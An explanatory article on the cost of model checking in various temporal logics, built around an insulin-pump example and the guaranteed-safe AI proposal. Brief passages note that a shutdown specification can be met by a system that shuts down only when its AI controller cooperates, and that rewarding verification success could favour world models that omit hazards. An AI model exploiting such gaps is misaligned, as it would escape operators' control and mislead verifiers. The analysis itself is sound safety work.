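# The computational cost of checking safety specifications in different temporal logics

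## Models, specifications and how the cost of checking is measured

Model checking is an algorithmic method for deciding whether a formal model of a system satisfies a specification. The model is typically a finite graph of the system's possible states. The specification is a formula in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things unfold over time, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". If the model does not satisfy the formula, the checking program can usually supply a counterexample, which is a possible history of the system that violates the formula.

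Researchers developed model checking in the early 1980s, and engineers have since applied it to circuits, communication protocols and control software. One success was finding a flaw in the Needham–Schroeder protocol, a three-message exchange by which two parties on an insecure network convince each other of their identity. Merz, in *Model Checking*, reports that the protocol had been public for some 17 years before model checking exposed the flaw. Merz's own model of the protocol has only three agents, lets each honest agent take part in a single exchange, and lets the intruder store only one message. On that model, the checker SPIN finds the attack in a fraction of a second. After Merz repairs the faulty message, SPIN confirms every formula, but Merz adds that this does not prove the protocol correct. A model checker's result applies only to the model, and this one is too small to show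 errors that arise when several exchanges interfere with one another.

The time needed to check a specification depends on the logic and the kind of model. For some combinations, it grows in proportion to the size of the model. For others, it grows exponentially or doubly exponentially, and for some, no algorithm can give the right answer every time.

### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

These costs matter for a recent proposal in AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of AI systems for critical uses should not rely on testing alone, because testing can miss serious faults. They want such systems to have a quantitative guarantee, which requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces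 an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The world model is necessary because harm usually depends on outcomes. A proof about an insulin pump's software can establish that a certain glucose reading leads to a certain dose, but whether that dose hurts the patient depends on the patient's body, so the model has to represent the body. Human behaviour is hard to model both accurately and intelligibly, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a nondeterministic model, which contains a set of ways a person might behave. The verifier then has to show that the specification holds for each of them.

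Under the proposal, the certificate can be a proof that the system always complies, a proven upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing resources grow. None of these guarantees is more reliable than the world model it depends on. Suppose the specification covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues reckon that a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model should then satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 90 per cent.

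Model checking is one way to do verification, but it does not do validation. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users and society. If the formula for "no overdose" contains the wrong threshold, a model checker will still check the system against that threshold.

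### Kripke structures and runs

The simplest kind of world model is the Kripke structure, a finite graph of states and transitions in which each state is labelled with the basic facts true there. Esparza, Kupferman and Vardi, in *Verification*, write it as K = (AP, W, R, W₀, ℓ), where AP is the set of basic facts, or atomic propositions, W is the set of states, R is the set of transitions, W₀ is the set of possible starting states, and ℓ is the function that labels each state. Every state must have at least one outgoing transition, so that no history ends.

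A crude model of an insulin pump controlled by an AI system has three states: idle, dosing and alarm. The pump starts in idle. From idle it can stay idle or begin dosing. From dosing it can return to idle or go into alarm. From alarm it can stay in alarm or return to idle. The model has six transitions, and each state's only label is its name.

The graph does not determine which of two available transitions the pump takes. That may depend on the AI controller, the patient or a blocked tube, so a checker has to allow for both transitions. A richer model could attach probabilities to the transitions, add clocks that measure the time between doses, represent the patient's glucose as a continuous quantity, or hold the records of many patients. Each addition can change how much computation checking takes, sometimes drastically.

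A run is an infinite path through the graph from a starting state, representing one possible complete history of the system. The pump may stay idle forever, alternate between idle and dosing, or go from idle to dosing to alarm and stay in alarm because nobody clears it. Even these three states produce infinitely many runs, so a checker cannot try them one by one.

### Temporal operators and path quantifiers

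Temporal logics build formulas from atomic propositions, the usual connectives (not, and, or, implies) and a few operators about time. At a given step of a run, with p and q standing for any formulas:

- X p ("next") is true if p is true one step later.
- F p ("eventually") is true if p is true now or at some later step.
- G p ("always") is true if p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q ("until") is true if q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

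Linear temporal logic, or LTL, uses exactly these operators, and an LTL formula holds in a model when it is true of every run. The formula G(dosing → X ¬dosing) means that no dose continues into a second step. It holds for the pump, since no transition leads from dosing back to dosing. The formula G(alarm → F idle) means that the pump always returns to idle after an alarm, and it fails on the run that gets stuck in alarm. The formula (¬alarm) U dosing requires that a dose occur and that no alarm come before it. The pump cannot reach alarm without dosing first, but the formula still fails on the run that stays idle forever, because no dose occurs.

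LTL formulas describe runs one at a time. The branching-time logics CTL and CTL* can also describe which futures are possible from a given state. They add two path quantifiers: A, "on every path from here", and E, "on at least one path from here". Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, unroll the graph into an infinite tree that branches wherever the system has a choice. AF p means that p is inevitable, EF p means that p is possible, AG p means that p is true everywhere in the tree, and EG p means that p is true throughout at least one path. In CTL every temporal operator must directly follow a quantifier, as in these four formulas, but CTL* removes this restriction.

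For the pump, AG EF idle is true because the pump can return to idle from every state it can reach, including the alarm state if somebody resets the alarm. AG AF idle is false because nothing guarantees that somebody will reset it, so the alarm may sound forever.

### Safety and liveness

In formal methods, "safety" has a technical meaning. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a property as a set P of infinite sequences of states. P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite prefix, later called a bad prefix, with no continuation in P. A violation therefore happens at an identifiable moment. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence has at least one continuation in P.

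"The pump never doses in two consecutive steps" is a safety property, because once two consecutive dosing steps occur, no later step can undo the violation. "Every alarm eventually clears" is a liveness property, because even after a million steps of alarm, it may still clear at the next step. Adding a deadline, as in "every alarm clears within ten steps", makes it a safety property, because eleven alarm steps in a row refute it.

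Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. The formula (¬alarm) U dosing combines a safety property, that no alarm precedes the first dose, with a liveness property, that a dose eventually comes. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the following argument does not. Given a property P, let S be the set of sequences whose every finite beginning can be continued to a sequence in P. S is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L contain every sequence that is in P or outside S. The intersection of S and L is then P. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence has a continuation in L, either one that is in P or, if there is none, any continuation at all, since they are all outside S.

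Safety properties alone make a poor specification. Mutual exclusion, for example, requires that two processes never be in their critical sections at the same time. Lamport points out in *Liveness* that an algorithm trivially satisfies this requirement if no process ever enters its critical section. Likewise, a pump that never doses never causes an overdose, but it will kill a patient who depends on insulin. Dalrymple and colleagues state in a footnote that they use "safety" more broadly than formal methods does, to mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour. Such a specification can include liveness properties, and for the pump it would have to include either those or deadlines.

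### The ladder of complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the input length n in the worst case. A complexity class is the set of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve within a given limit on time or memory.

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NL | An algorithm that may guess needs working memory proportional only to log n. |
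| P | An algorithm needs time at most polynomial in n. |
| NP and coNP | For NP, every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time; for coNP, every "no" has one. |
| PSPACE | An algorithm needs memory at most polynomial in n, however long it runs. |
| EXPTIME | An algorithm needs time at most exponential in a polynomial of n. |
| EXPSPACE | An algorithm needs memory at most exponential in a polynomial of n. |
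| 2EXPTIME | An algorithm needs time at most doubly exponential, 2 to the power 2 to the power of a polynomial of n. |
| Non-elementary | An algorithm exists, but no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds its running time. |
| Undecidable | No algorithm halts with the right answer on every input. |

The quantities in the upper rows quickly grow beyond what is physically possible. If n is 10, then 2ⁿ is 1,024 and 2 to the power 2ⁿ has 309 digits. Yet some natural checking problems belong in these rows. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* that checking concurrent probabilistic programs against LTL formulas is complete for double exponential time.

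Graph search is in NL. To find a path between two states, an algorithm can repeatedly guess a next state and overwrite the old one, using a counter to stop after as many steps as there are states. Esparza and colleagues describe a similar search for a state that a path can visit again and again, which stores at most three states and a counter. Storing one state of a graph with 10²⁰ states takes 67 bits.

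A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it with little computation, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. A complete problem is therefore among the hardest in its class. The known inclusions are NL ⊆ P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME ⊆ EXPSPACE ⊆ 2EXPTIME, with coNP also between P and PSPACE. Theorists have proved that NL is strictly smaller than PSPACE, P than EXPTIME, PSPACE than EXPSPACE, and EXPTIME than 2EXPTIME. They have not proved that any particular pair of neighbouring classes in this chain differs, and P versus NP is the most famous of these open questions. Non-elementary problems lie outside 2EXPTIME, and undecidable problems lie outside every class of solvable problems.

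An EXPTIME-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has found one for a PSPACE-complete problem either, but nobody has proved that none exists.

### Combined and program complexity

A model-checking problem has two inputs, the model and the formula, so measuring complexity by a single input size n doesn't show which of them makes the problem hard. Combined complexity lets both inputs vary. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 2000) defines program complexity as the complexity in terms of the size of the model, with the formula fixed.

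The two measures give very different impressions of how hard LTL is to check. Its combined complexity is PSPACE-complete. But *A Parametric Analysis of the State Explosion Problem in Model Checking* (Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen, 2002) cites a 1985 result that the check takes time O(|S| × 2^|φ|), where |S| is the size of the model and |φ| the length of the formula. The exponential factor is about a thousand for a formula of length 10 and about a million for length 20, but for a fixed formula, doubling the model only doubles the bound. According to Demri and Schnoebelen (2001), the usual explanation of why LTL tools work in practice is that the bound grows only linearly with the model, that PSPACE-completeness describes the worst case, and that the formulas people write tend to be simple.

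Kupferman and colleagues found that the program complexity of both CTL and CTL* is NL-complete, which means that checking a fixed formula is about as hard as finding a path in a graph. Program complexity is the more useful measure for a manufacturer with ten settled requirements and a pump model that gains detail every year. Combined complexity, which also counts the length of the formula, matters more to someone who generates long specifications by machine.

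### State explosion

Checking can take a long time even when the running time is linear in the size of the model, because the model is usually large. Engineers usually describe a system's components instead of writing out a Kripke structure state by state. The graph is the product of these components, with one global state for each combination of component states. Demri and colleagues compare the size of the description of components A₁ to Aₖ, which is |A₁| + … + |Aₖ|, with the size of the graph, which can reach |A₁| × … × |Aₖ|. Twenty components of ten states each take 200 states to describe but have 10²⁰ combinations. A program that examined a billion combinations a second would need more than 3,000 years to examine them all.

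This growth is called state explosion, and it affects even modest systems. A hospital ward with twenty of the three-state pumps, all running independently, has 3²⁰ joint states, or about 3.5 billion. Variables have the same effect as components. Merz notes that the state space of a program with shared variables is the product of the variables' ranges, so a single 32-bit integer contributes a factor of about 4.3 billion.

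Kupferman and colleagues showed that checking a fixed CTL or CTL* formula goes from NL-complete to PSPACE-complete when the cost is measured against the size of the list of components instead of the finished graph. PSPACE suffices because their algorithm needs only memory polynomial in the logarithm of the number of states, and the number of states is at most exponential in the size of the list.

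The hardness proof encodes a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, as a set of components. Each memory cell becomes a process whose state records the cell's symbol and, if the machine is reading that cell, the machine's internal state. Neighbouring processes synchronise when the machine moves between their cells. The machine accepts exactly when the formula EF accept holds in the product. Polynomially many components and a two-symbol formula can therefore encode any computation that fits into polynomial memory. For the alternation-free µ-calculus, a logic with operators for recursive definitions, describing the system as a list of components instead of an explicit state graph raises the complexity from P-complete to EXPTIME-complete, so checking provably takes exponential time in the worst case.

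If the number of components, k, is fixed, the product of components of size n has at most nᵏ states, which is polynomial in n. But the exponent grows with k, and with twenty components, doubling the size of each one multiplies the bound by about a million. In an algorithm that ran in time f(k) × nᶜ, extra components would enlarge the factor f(k) and leave the exponent c unchanged. Demri and colleagues found that such an algorithm very probably does not exist for any of the problems they considered, including plain reachability.

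## Which properties need which logic and which kind of world model

The computation a check requires depends on the logic, which in turn depends on what the specification has to express. The table lists ten requirements that a manufacturer might place on the insulin pump, each with the least expressive common logic in which it can be expressed. Several of these requirements need a richer model than one with only the three states idle, dosing and alarm. A subscript such as ≤60 on F sets a deadline, P≤0.001 means "with probability at most 0.001", and π and π′ stand for any two runs.

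| Requirement | Formula | Logic | The model must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pump never doses while in alarm (invariant) | G ¬(dosing ∧ alarm) | LTL or CTL | states and transitions |
| Every alarm eventually clears (response) | G(alarm → F idle) | LTL or CTL | states and transitions |
| A reset always stays possible | AG EF idle | CTL | the choices open in each state |
| Alarms eventually stop for good | FG ¬alarm | LTL | the set of runs |
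| A reset that stays available gets used (strong fairness) | GF alarm → GF idle | LTL | the set of runs |
| An overdose within 1,000 steps is improbable | P≤0.001 (F≤1000 overdose) | PCTL | transition probabilities |
| Every alarm clears within 60 seconds | G(alarm → F≤60 idle) | MITL or TCTL | clocks |
| Glucose never stays below 70 for a full 15 minutes | G F≤15 (glucose ≥ 70) | STL | real-valued signals |
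| Every patient who is due a dose gets one | G ∀x (due(x) → F dosed(x)) | first-order LTL | a domain of patients |
| Outsiders cannot infer a diagnosis (non-interference) | ∀π ∀π′ (same visible inputs → same visible outputs) | HyperLTL | all runs, with visible facts marked |

### Where LTL and CTL overlap

The invariant and the response can each be written in either LTL or CTL. The CTL versions, AG ¬(dosing ∧ alarm) and AG(alarm → AF idle), hold in exactly the same models as the LTL versions. Boker and Shaulian (2018), in *Automaton-Based Criteria for Membership in CTL*, cite Eisner and Fisman's judgement that the vast majority of properties used in practice can be expressed in both logics.

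It is hard to tell whether a given formula can be expressed in both CTL and LTL. Clarke and Draghicescu published an algorithm in 1988 that decides whether a CTL formula has an LTL equivalent, but Boker and Shaulian report that thirty years later nobody had an algorithm for deciding whether an LTL formula has a CTL equivalent. Even very short LTL formulas can lack one. F(idle ∧ X idle) requires the pump to rest for two consecutive steps at some point, and Emerson and Halpern proved in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited* (1986) that CTL cannot express properties of this form. The obvious candidate, AF(idle ∧ AX idle), is too strong because it requires every run to reach an idle state whose successors are all idle too.

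Requirements about whole stretches of time, such as "the line pressure stays normal throughout every infusion", do not by themselves require a logic other than LTL. *Interval vs. Point Temporal Logic Model Checking* (Bozzelli, Molinari and colleagues, 2017) studies a logic whose formulas describe intervals instead of single steps. When interpreted over individual runs, this logic can express exactly what LTL can, although it is at least exponentially more succinct.

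### Being able to return and having to return

The CTL formula AG EF idle requires that the pump can return to idle from every state it can reach, and the pump satisfies it. The LTL formula GF idle requires that every run actually visits idle infinitely often. It fails because in one run the pump stays in alarm forever, as could happen if nobody pressed a reset button.

No LTL formula can express AG EF idle. Suppose that some formula φ did. The pump satisfies AG EF idle, so φ would be true of all its runs. Removing the transition from alarm to idle, as if the manufacturer had left out the reset button, adds no new runs, so φ is also true of every run of the altered pump. But the altered pump cannot leave alarm, so AG EF idle is false of it, which contradicts the assumption. Emerson and Halpern used the same argument on a two-state model to show that LTL cannot express even EF p. In practice,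 this means that the pump without a reset button satisfies every LTL specification that the complete pump satisfies.

In *Formal Specification*, Tripakis (2019) gives "it is possible to recover from any fault" as an example of a property that is not linear. Emerson and Halpern give another example, in which several processes each serve a terminal and share a critical section. A process may wait forever for a keystroke, or it may receive one and then try to enter the section. The linear requirement that each process "waits forever or eventually tries" also allows a degenerate program in which every process always tries. To exclude that program, the specification must also require that both futures be possible.

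Similar requirements arise for AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues list hardware with a remote kill-switch among what developers could prove in the near term, and the requirement that a shutdown always stays possible has the form AG EF off. This formula doesn't guarantee that the operator can force a shutdown, because EF off is true if any combination of choices, including the AI system's own, leads to off. A machine that shuts down only when its AI controller cooperates would satisfy the formula. To require that the operator can force a shutdown, a specification has to separate the operator's choices from the machine's, as the rules of a game separate the players' moves.

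### Eventually always, and fairness

FG ¬alarm means that from some point on there are no more alarms. The nearest CTL formula, AF AG ¬alarm, is stronger, as a pump with an ageing sensor shows. The pump may keep the old sensor forever, or it may raise a single one-step alarm, after which a technician fits a new sensor that never fails. No run contains more than one alarm, so FG ¬alarm holds. But on the run that keeps the old sensor forever, an alarm remains possible at every step, so AG ¬alarm is never true and AF AG ¬alarm fails.

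To rule out every other CTL formula, Emerson and Halpern constructed two infinite sequences of models. Every model in the first sequence has a run on which p is true infinitely often, and no model in the second does. No CTL formula of length i or less distinguishes the i-th model of one sequence from the i-th model of the other. Every formula has a finite length, so every formula fails to distinguish some pair. "Some run makes p true infinitely often" is the negation of FG ¬p, and CTL allows negation, so CTL cannot express FG ¬p either.

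*From Linear Time to Branching Time* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2005) explains the limit by proving that the alternation-free µ-calculus, into which CTL translates, can express a linear-time property exactly when some deterministic Büchi automaton recognises it. A Büchi automaton is a finite automaton that reads infinite runs and accepts those on which it visits an accepting state infinitely often. It is deterministic if its current state and the next input always determine its next state. No deterministic Büchi automaton recognises FG p. One that did would have to visit an accepting state during any long enough stretch of p. It would then also accept a run in which a single violation of p follows each such visit, even though that run contains infinitely many violations.

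Strong fairness requires that an action which is available infinitely often eventually happens. The pump can be reset whenever it is in alarm, so its fairness condition can be written as GF alarm → GF idle. The run that stays in alarm forever violates this condition. Under this assumption every alarm clears, and LTL can state both the assumption and the conclusion in one formula, (GF alarm → GF idle) → G(alarm → F idle), whereas CTL cannot express strong fairness.

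Lamport argued in 1980 that linear time was the better framework for concurrent programs, partly because of fairness. Emerson and Halpern replied that his comparison covered only two logics. They defined CTL*, in which one specification can contain both A(GF alarm → GF idle) and AG EF idle. They concluded that linear-time logic is generally adequate for verifying an existing program, because the verifier usually wants to know what holds on all runs. They recommended branching time when a specification must guarantee that alternative runs exist.

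### Probabilities, deadlines, patients and pairs of runs

Neither LTL nor CTL can express a numerical bound on the probability of harm. PCTL can, because it replaces the quantifiers A and E with bounds on probability. A property can hold with probability 1 even if some runs violate it. Suppose that at each step of an alarm somebody resets the pump with probability 0.1. The chance that the alarm is still sounding after 50 steps is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent, and the chance that it sounds forever is zero. A PCTL formula that requires a return to idle with probability 1 therefore holds, but the LTL formula GF idle fails because the run that never leaves alarm is still a path through the graph.

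A deadline counted in steps needs no new logic. "Idle within two steps" is short for idle ∨ X idle ∨ XX idle, and longer deadlines only make the formula longer. But if events can happen at any real-valued time, a deadline in seconds needs a timed logic such as MITL, which adds time intervals to the operators of LTL, or TCTL, which adds deadlines to CTL.

Properties about signal thresholds sometimes don't need a special logic either. If the engineers label every state in which glucose is below 70 as "low", an LTL formula can refer to that label. Signal temporal logic (STL) works directly on the glucose curve. Its basic statements compare a real-valued signal with a number, and its operators have time bounds.

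For a ward with twenty named patients, a rule about every patient is a conjunction of twenty LTL formulas. If patients come and go with no fixed limit on their number, the rule needs the quantifier ∀x and therefore a first-order temporal logic.

Non-interference cannot be expressed in LTL either, but for another reason. Suppose a pump has only one possible run, in which the patient has a certain diagnosis and a status light stays on. A second pump also has only one, in which the patient does not have the diagnosis and the light stays off. Neither pump leaks the diagnosis through the light, since neither light could have behaved differently. A third pump that can produce both runs does leak it. An LTL formula that is true of each run separately is also true of the third pump, so no LTL formula is true of the first two pumps and false of the third. CTL* cannot express non-interference either,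 because each new path quantifier starts a fresh path and the formula can no longer refer to the old one. HyperLTL gives each run a name, so a formula can compare runs step by step.

### What each logic demands of the model

Whether a system satisfies an LTL property depends only on its set of runs. Farzan (2020), in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, quotes the standard result that two systems satisfy the same linear-time properties exactly when they have the same traces, where a trace is the sequence of labels along a run.

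Checking CTL properties also requires knowing which choices were open at each point. In the pump, the dosing state leads to either idle or alarm. A second pump could have two dosing states with the same label, one leading only to idle and the other only to alarm, as if the tube were already clear or blocked when the dose began. Both pumps have the same traces, so even complete logs of their labels cannot distinguish them. Yet AG(dosing → EX idle), which requires idle to be a possible next state whenever the pump is dosing, is true of the first pump and false of the second.

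Logs that record full states are more useful, but only under assumptions that Emerson and Halpern describe. A set of infinite paths comes from a transition graph exactly when it meets three conditions. Removing the first state from a path in the set must leave a path in the set. If two paths in the set pass through the same state, following one up to that state and the other from there must also give a path in the set. And an infinite sequence must be in the set if each of its finite beginnings is also the beginning of some path in the set.

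The second condition fails if the states leave out something that matters. Insulin goes on acting after a dose, so if the idle state covers both a patient with no active insulin and a patient who has just had a dose, the graph contains runs that combine the past of one with the future of the other. The endless alarm results from the third condition. Every alarm in a hospital's records ended, but if the model always allows an alarm to last one more step, it also contains a run in which the alarm never ends. The model needs either a fairness assumption to remove that run or probabilities to make it negligible.

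PCTL needs a model that gives a probability for every random outcome. On the plain three-state graph, "an overdose has probability at most 0.001" is neither true nor false. If the controller or the environment also makes choices, the natural model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each chosen action has a random outcome. A guarantee then has to hold even for the worst choices. TCTL needs a model with clocks, such as a timed automaton, because a transition in a Kripke structure has no duration. A recorded glucose curve is enough to evaluate an STL formula on one patient's day, but a guarantee about all days needs a model that generates every possible curve.

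Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model, where feasible, to over-approximate the system's possible effects. This is safe for LTL, because the model then contains every real run, so a formula that is true of all the model's runs is also true of the real ones. But it is dangerous for AG EF idle, because the reset that makes the formula true may exist only in the model.

The same problem arises when a nondeterministic model represents people by a set of possible behaviours. If the set includes a nurse who never presses reset, AG EF idle fails for that nurse. But if the model merges all the nurses into one graph, where pressing and not pressing are both possible at every step, AG EF idle holds. For LTL, the two approaches give the same result if the set contains every pattern of pressing, because some nurse could then produce each run in the merged graph. For CTL, the results can differ,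 so the specification's author has to choose between the approaches.

### Specification languages in the guaranteed-safe proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues leave the choice of logic open in their proposal. A safety specification could be a PCTL formula or a set of linear inequalities on the probabilities of reaching certain states. It could also include counterfactual queries or hyperproperties such as non-interference, which concern sets of runs. They note that reward functions typically cannot express such properties, although a bounded reward function can itself serve as a specification.

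Answering a counterfactual query, such as whether a patient would have been harmed if the pump had withheld a particular dose, requires a causal model. Transition probabilities give the frequency of harm among patients who receive the dose and among those who do not, but they do not determine what would have happened to this patient under the other choice.

The proposal excludes unbounded evaluations of the state of the world, such as "the more healthy years for patients, the better". Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that can be satisfied completely, such as a requirement with a threshold, so that the system has no reason to keep optimising.

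They also allow a formula's basic facts to come from neural networks, which could supply concepts that are hard to define by hand, such as "the patient is in distress". A model checker can still check the temporal part of such a formula exactly, but the result applies to what the network classifies as distress.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide. Level 0 has no explicit model. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which developers test against models that scientists have built. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models, and at level 4, the model is formally proven to be a sound abstraction of physical laws. Level 5 also has no world model, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds. One system can mix levels, for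 example by using a higher-level model for its sensors than for the people around it.

This scale mostly measures how far one can trust the model, not which logics it supports. Even a fully audited model cannot be used to check whether a system meets a deadline in seconds if the model has no clocks. Level 1 is an exception because a black box has no graph for a model checker to search.

### What samples from a black-box simulator can establish

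A simulator that yields only sample runs can refute a safety property, because a single run with a bad prefix is a counterexample. Runs without violations never prove the property, but they can support a bound on its probability of failing within a fixed number of steps. If each run has probability p of a violation and the runs are independent, the probability that N runs contain no violation is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.001, this falls below 5 per cent at N = 2,995. About 3,000 runs without a violation therefore support a bound of one in a thousand at 95 per cent confidence, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million.

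Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. They are right that this is probable, but the evidence is modest, because a car with exactly that failure rate would complete a million miles without a failure about 37 per cent of the time. They add that the estimate may no longer hold if human drivers start driving more aggressively around autonomous cars.

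Samples cannot settle GF idle without further assumptions, because no finite run confirms or refutes it. Adding a deadline makes it testable with samples. AG EF idle is harder because the tester has to check EF idle from every reachable state. If the simulator can start from any chosen state, one sample that reaches idle proves EF idle for that state, but a thousand samples that don't reach it may only mean that resets are rare. For non-interference, the tester can run the simulator twice with the same visible inputs and random numbers but a different diagnosis. If the visible outputs differ, there is a leak, but matching outputs don't rule out a leak on other inputs.

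Dalrymple and colleagues also grade verifiers from 0 to 10, and consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough for the guarantees they want. Randomised tests and fuzzing, which searches automatically for inputs that cause failures, are at levels 3 to 5. Level 8 requires a formula for how much of the state space a finite search has not covered, and level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. The 95 per cent bounds above do not reach level 9, because the sampling may produce a wrong bound one time in twenty.

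### Learning a world model that a checker can analyse

One option is to learn a model with a structure that a checker can search. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out an agenda in which an agent would learn to act while also learning a compact model of its environment, and a verifier would check that model repeatedly during training. The agent would need only a simulation of the environment, not an explicit description of its dynamics. The certificate would cover both whether the model satisfies the specification and how far the model departs from the environment.

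The second part is the difficult one. Researchers can already learn world models with a measurable abstraction error, but Delgrange notes that current estimates are conservative and often assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored environment. A learning agent breaks both assumptions. In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot that trained mostly in the main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has rarely been there and has not seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier would have to mark the route as uncertified until the robot has collected more data.

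A related method, safe policy improvement, keeps every model consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it improves on the current one under all of them. This treats ignorance about the model much as Dalrymple and colleagues treat human behaviour. According to Delgrange, the established versions need a lot of data and do not scale to general environments.

The choice of logic affects learning as well as checking. Delgrange reports that learning to satisfy LTL objectives is intractable in general, but that a discounted logic keeps much of LTL's expressive power and can be learned from samples with guarantees on error and confidence. Discounting gives later events less weight, so little depends on the distant future that no sample reaches.

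Delgrange also proposes that a language model write the world model as a program in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems. A probabilistic model checker would check the program against the specification and return any counterexamples, and the language model would revise the program. The agent would then act on the result, gather new observations and start again. Unlike a black-box simulator, such a program has explicit states and probabilities, so a PCTL formula has a definite truth value on it.

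Delgrange also suggests using successful verification as a reward for training the language model. But leaving the forklifts out of a program makes it easier to verify, so this reward would favour the omission unless the training also penalised programs that fail to predict what the robot observes.

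## LTL: linear in the model, exponential in the formula

An LTL formula holds in a model when every run satisfies it, and there may be infinitely many runs. The standard algorithm therefore looks for a single run that violates the formula. It negates the formula, translates the negation into a Büchi automaton, combines the automaton with the model, and searches the combined graph for a certain kind of cycle. Kupferman's *Automata Theory and Model Checking* presents the translation that Vardi and Wolper devised.

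The three-state insulin pump and the requirement GF idle, that the pump is idle infinitely often, show each step.

### Why the checker negates the formula

Negating the formula before building the automaton adds only one symbol to the formula. If a checker instead built an automaton for the formula itself, testing whether it accepts every run of the model would require the complement, an automaton that accepts exactly the runs the first one rejects. Complementing a Büchi automaton with n states can take 2 to the order of n log n states. Since n may already be exponential in the length of the formula, the total could be doubly exponential.

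This shortcut needs an LTL formula to negate, and some specifications can't be written as one. Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen give the example of requiring a fact, such as "the pump runs a self-test", to be true at every even-numbered step. A very small Büchi automaton expresses this, but no LTL formula does. An engineer can use the automaton as the specification, and because it is deterministic, its complement has at most twice as many states. If the automaton is nondeterministic, its complement can be exponentially larger.

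### Building the automaton from sets of subformulas

F ¬F idle, the negation of GF idle, means that from some step on, the pump is never idle. Whether a run satisfies it depends on three formulas: idle, F idle and F ¬F idle itself. Each state of the automaton is a set that specifies which of these are true at the current step.

Three formulas give eight combinations, but some are inconsistent. If idle is true now, F idle must also be true, and if F idle is false, F ¬F idle must be true. Five combinations are consistent, and Katoen (2007), in *Complexity and Correctness of LTL Model Checking*, calls the corresponding sets of formulas elementary. The automaton has to start in a set that contains F ¬F idle, because the run must satisfy that formula. Three sets contain it, and the other two cannot be reached from them. We call the three "now", "later" and "never", according to when the pump is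 idle.

| Set | idle | F idle | Possible next sets | Accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| now | true | true | now, later, never | no |
| later | false | true | now, later | no |
| never | false | false | never | yes |

Two rules determine which sets can follow the current one. X p is in the current set exactly when p is in the next set. p U q is in the current set exactly when q is in the current set, or when p is in the current set and p U q is in the next. F idle is short for "true U idle", so it is in the current set exactly when idle is in the current set or F idle is in the next. The set after "later" must therefore contain F idle, and the set after "never" must not.

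These rules relate only consecutive states, so they allow the automaton to stay in "later" forever, counting F idle as true at every step although the pump is never idle. The acceptance condition excludes such runs. For each subformula p U q, the automaton must be infinitely often in a set where q is true or p U q is false. For F idle, those sets are "now" and "never". For F ¬F idle, only "never" qualifies, so "never" can serve as the single accepting state for both conditions.

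Most formulas with several "until" or "eventually" operators do not simplify as easily. For these, the construction makes one copy of the automaton for each condition, and the run moves to the next copy whenever it meets the current condition. A run that cycles through all the copies infinitely often therefore meets every condition infinitely often.

### The product and the search for a cycle

The product pairs each pump state with the sets that agree with its label. Idle goes only with "now", while dosing and alarm each go with "later" or "never". A transition in the product must be a transition in both the pump and the automaton.

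| Product state | Possible next product states |
|---|---|
| (idle, now) | (idle, now), (dosing, later), (dosing, never) |
| (dosing, later) | (idle, now), (alarm, later) |
| (dosing, never) | (alarm, never) |
| (alarm, later) | (idle, now), (alarm, later) |
| (alarm, never) | (alarm, never) |

The pump violates GF idle exactly when the product has a reachable cycle through an accepting state. If a run of the product visits accepting states infinitely often, it must visit one of them twice, because the product is finite. This gives a path to that state and a cycle back to it. Conversely, following such a path and then repeating the cycle forever produces an accepting run.

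Here (alarm, never) has a transition to itself, and the path (idle, now), (dosing, never), (alarm, never) leads to it. Dropping the automaton's half of each pair gives the counterexample, in which the pump is idle, doses, goes into alarm and stays there forever. If every alarm lasted exactly one step, (alarm, never) would have no next state. The product would then have no accepting cycle, and GF idle would hold.

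Whenever a finite model violates an LTL formula, some counterexample consists of a finite beginning followed by a repeating cycle. A checker can therefore describe an infinite violation in full by printing these two finite parts.

### The time bound

For each subformula, a consistent set contains either the subformula or its negation, so a formula φ with m subformulas has at most 2ᵐ consistent sets. The copies for the acceptance conditions multiply this number by at most m. The automaton therefore has 2^O(|φ|) states, where |φ| is the length of the formula, and its product with a model K has size at most |K| × 2^O(|φ|).

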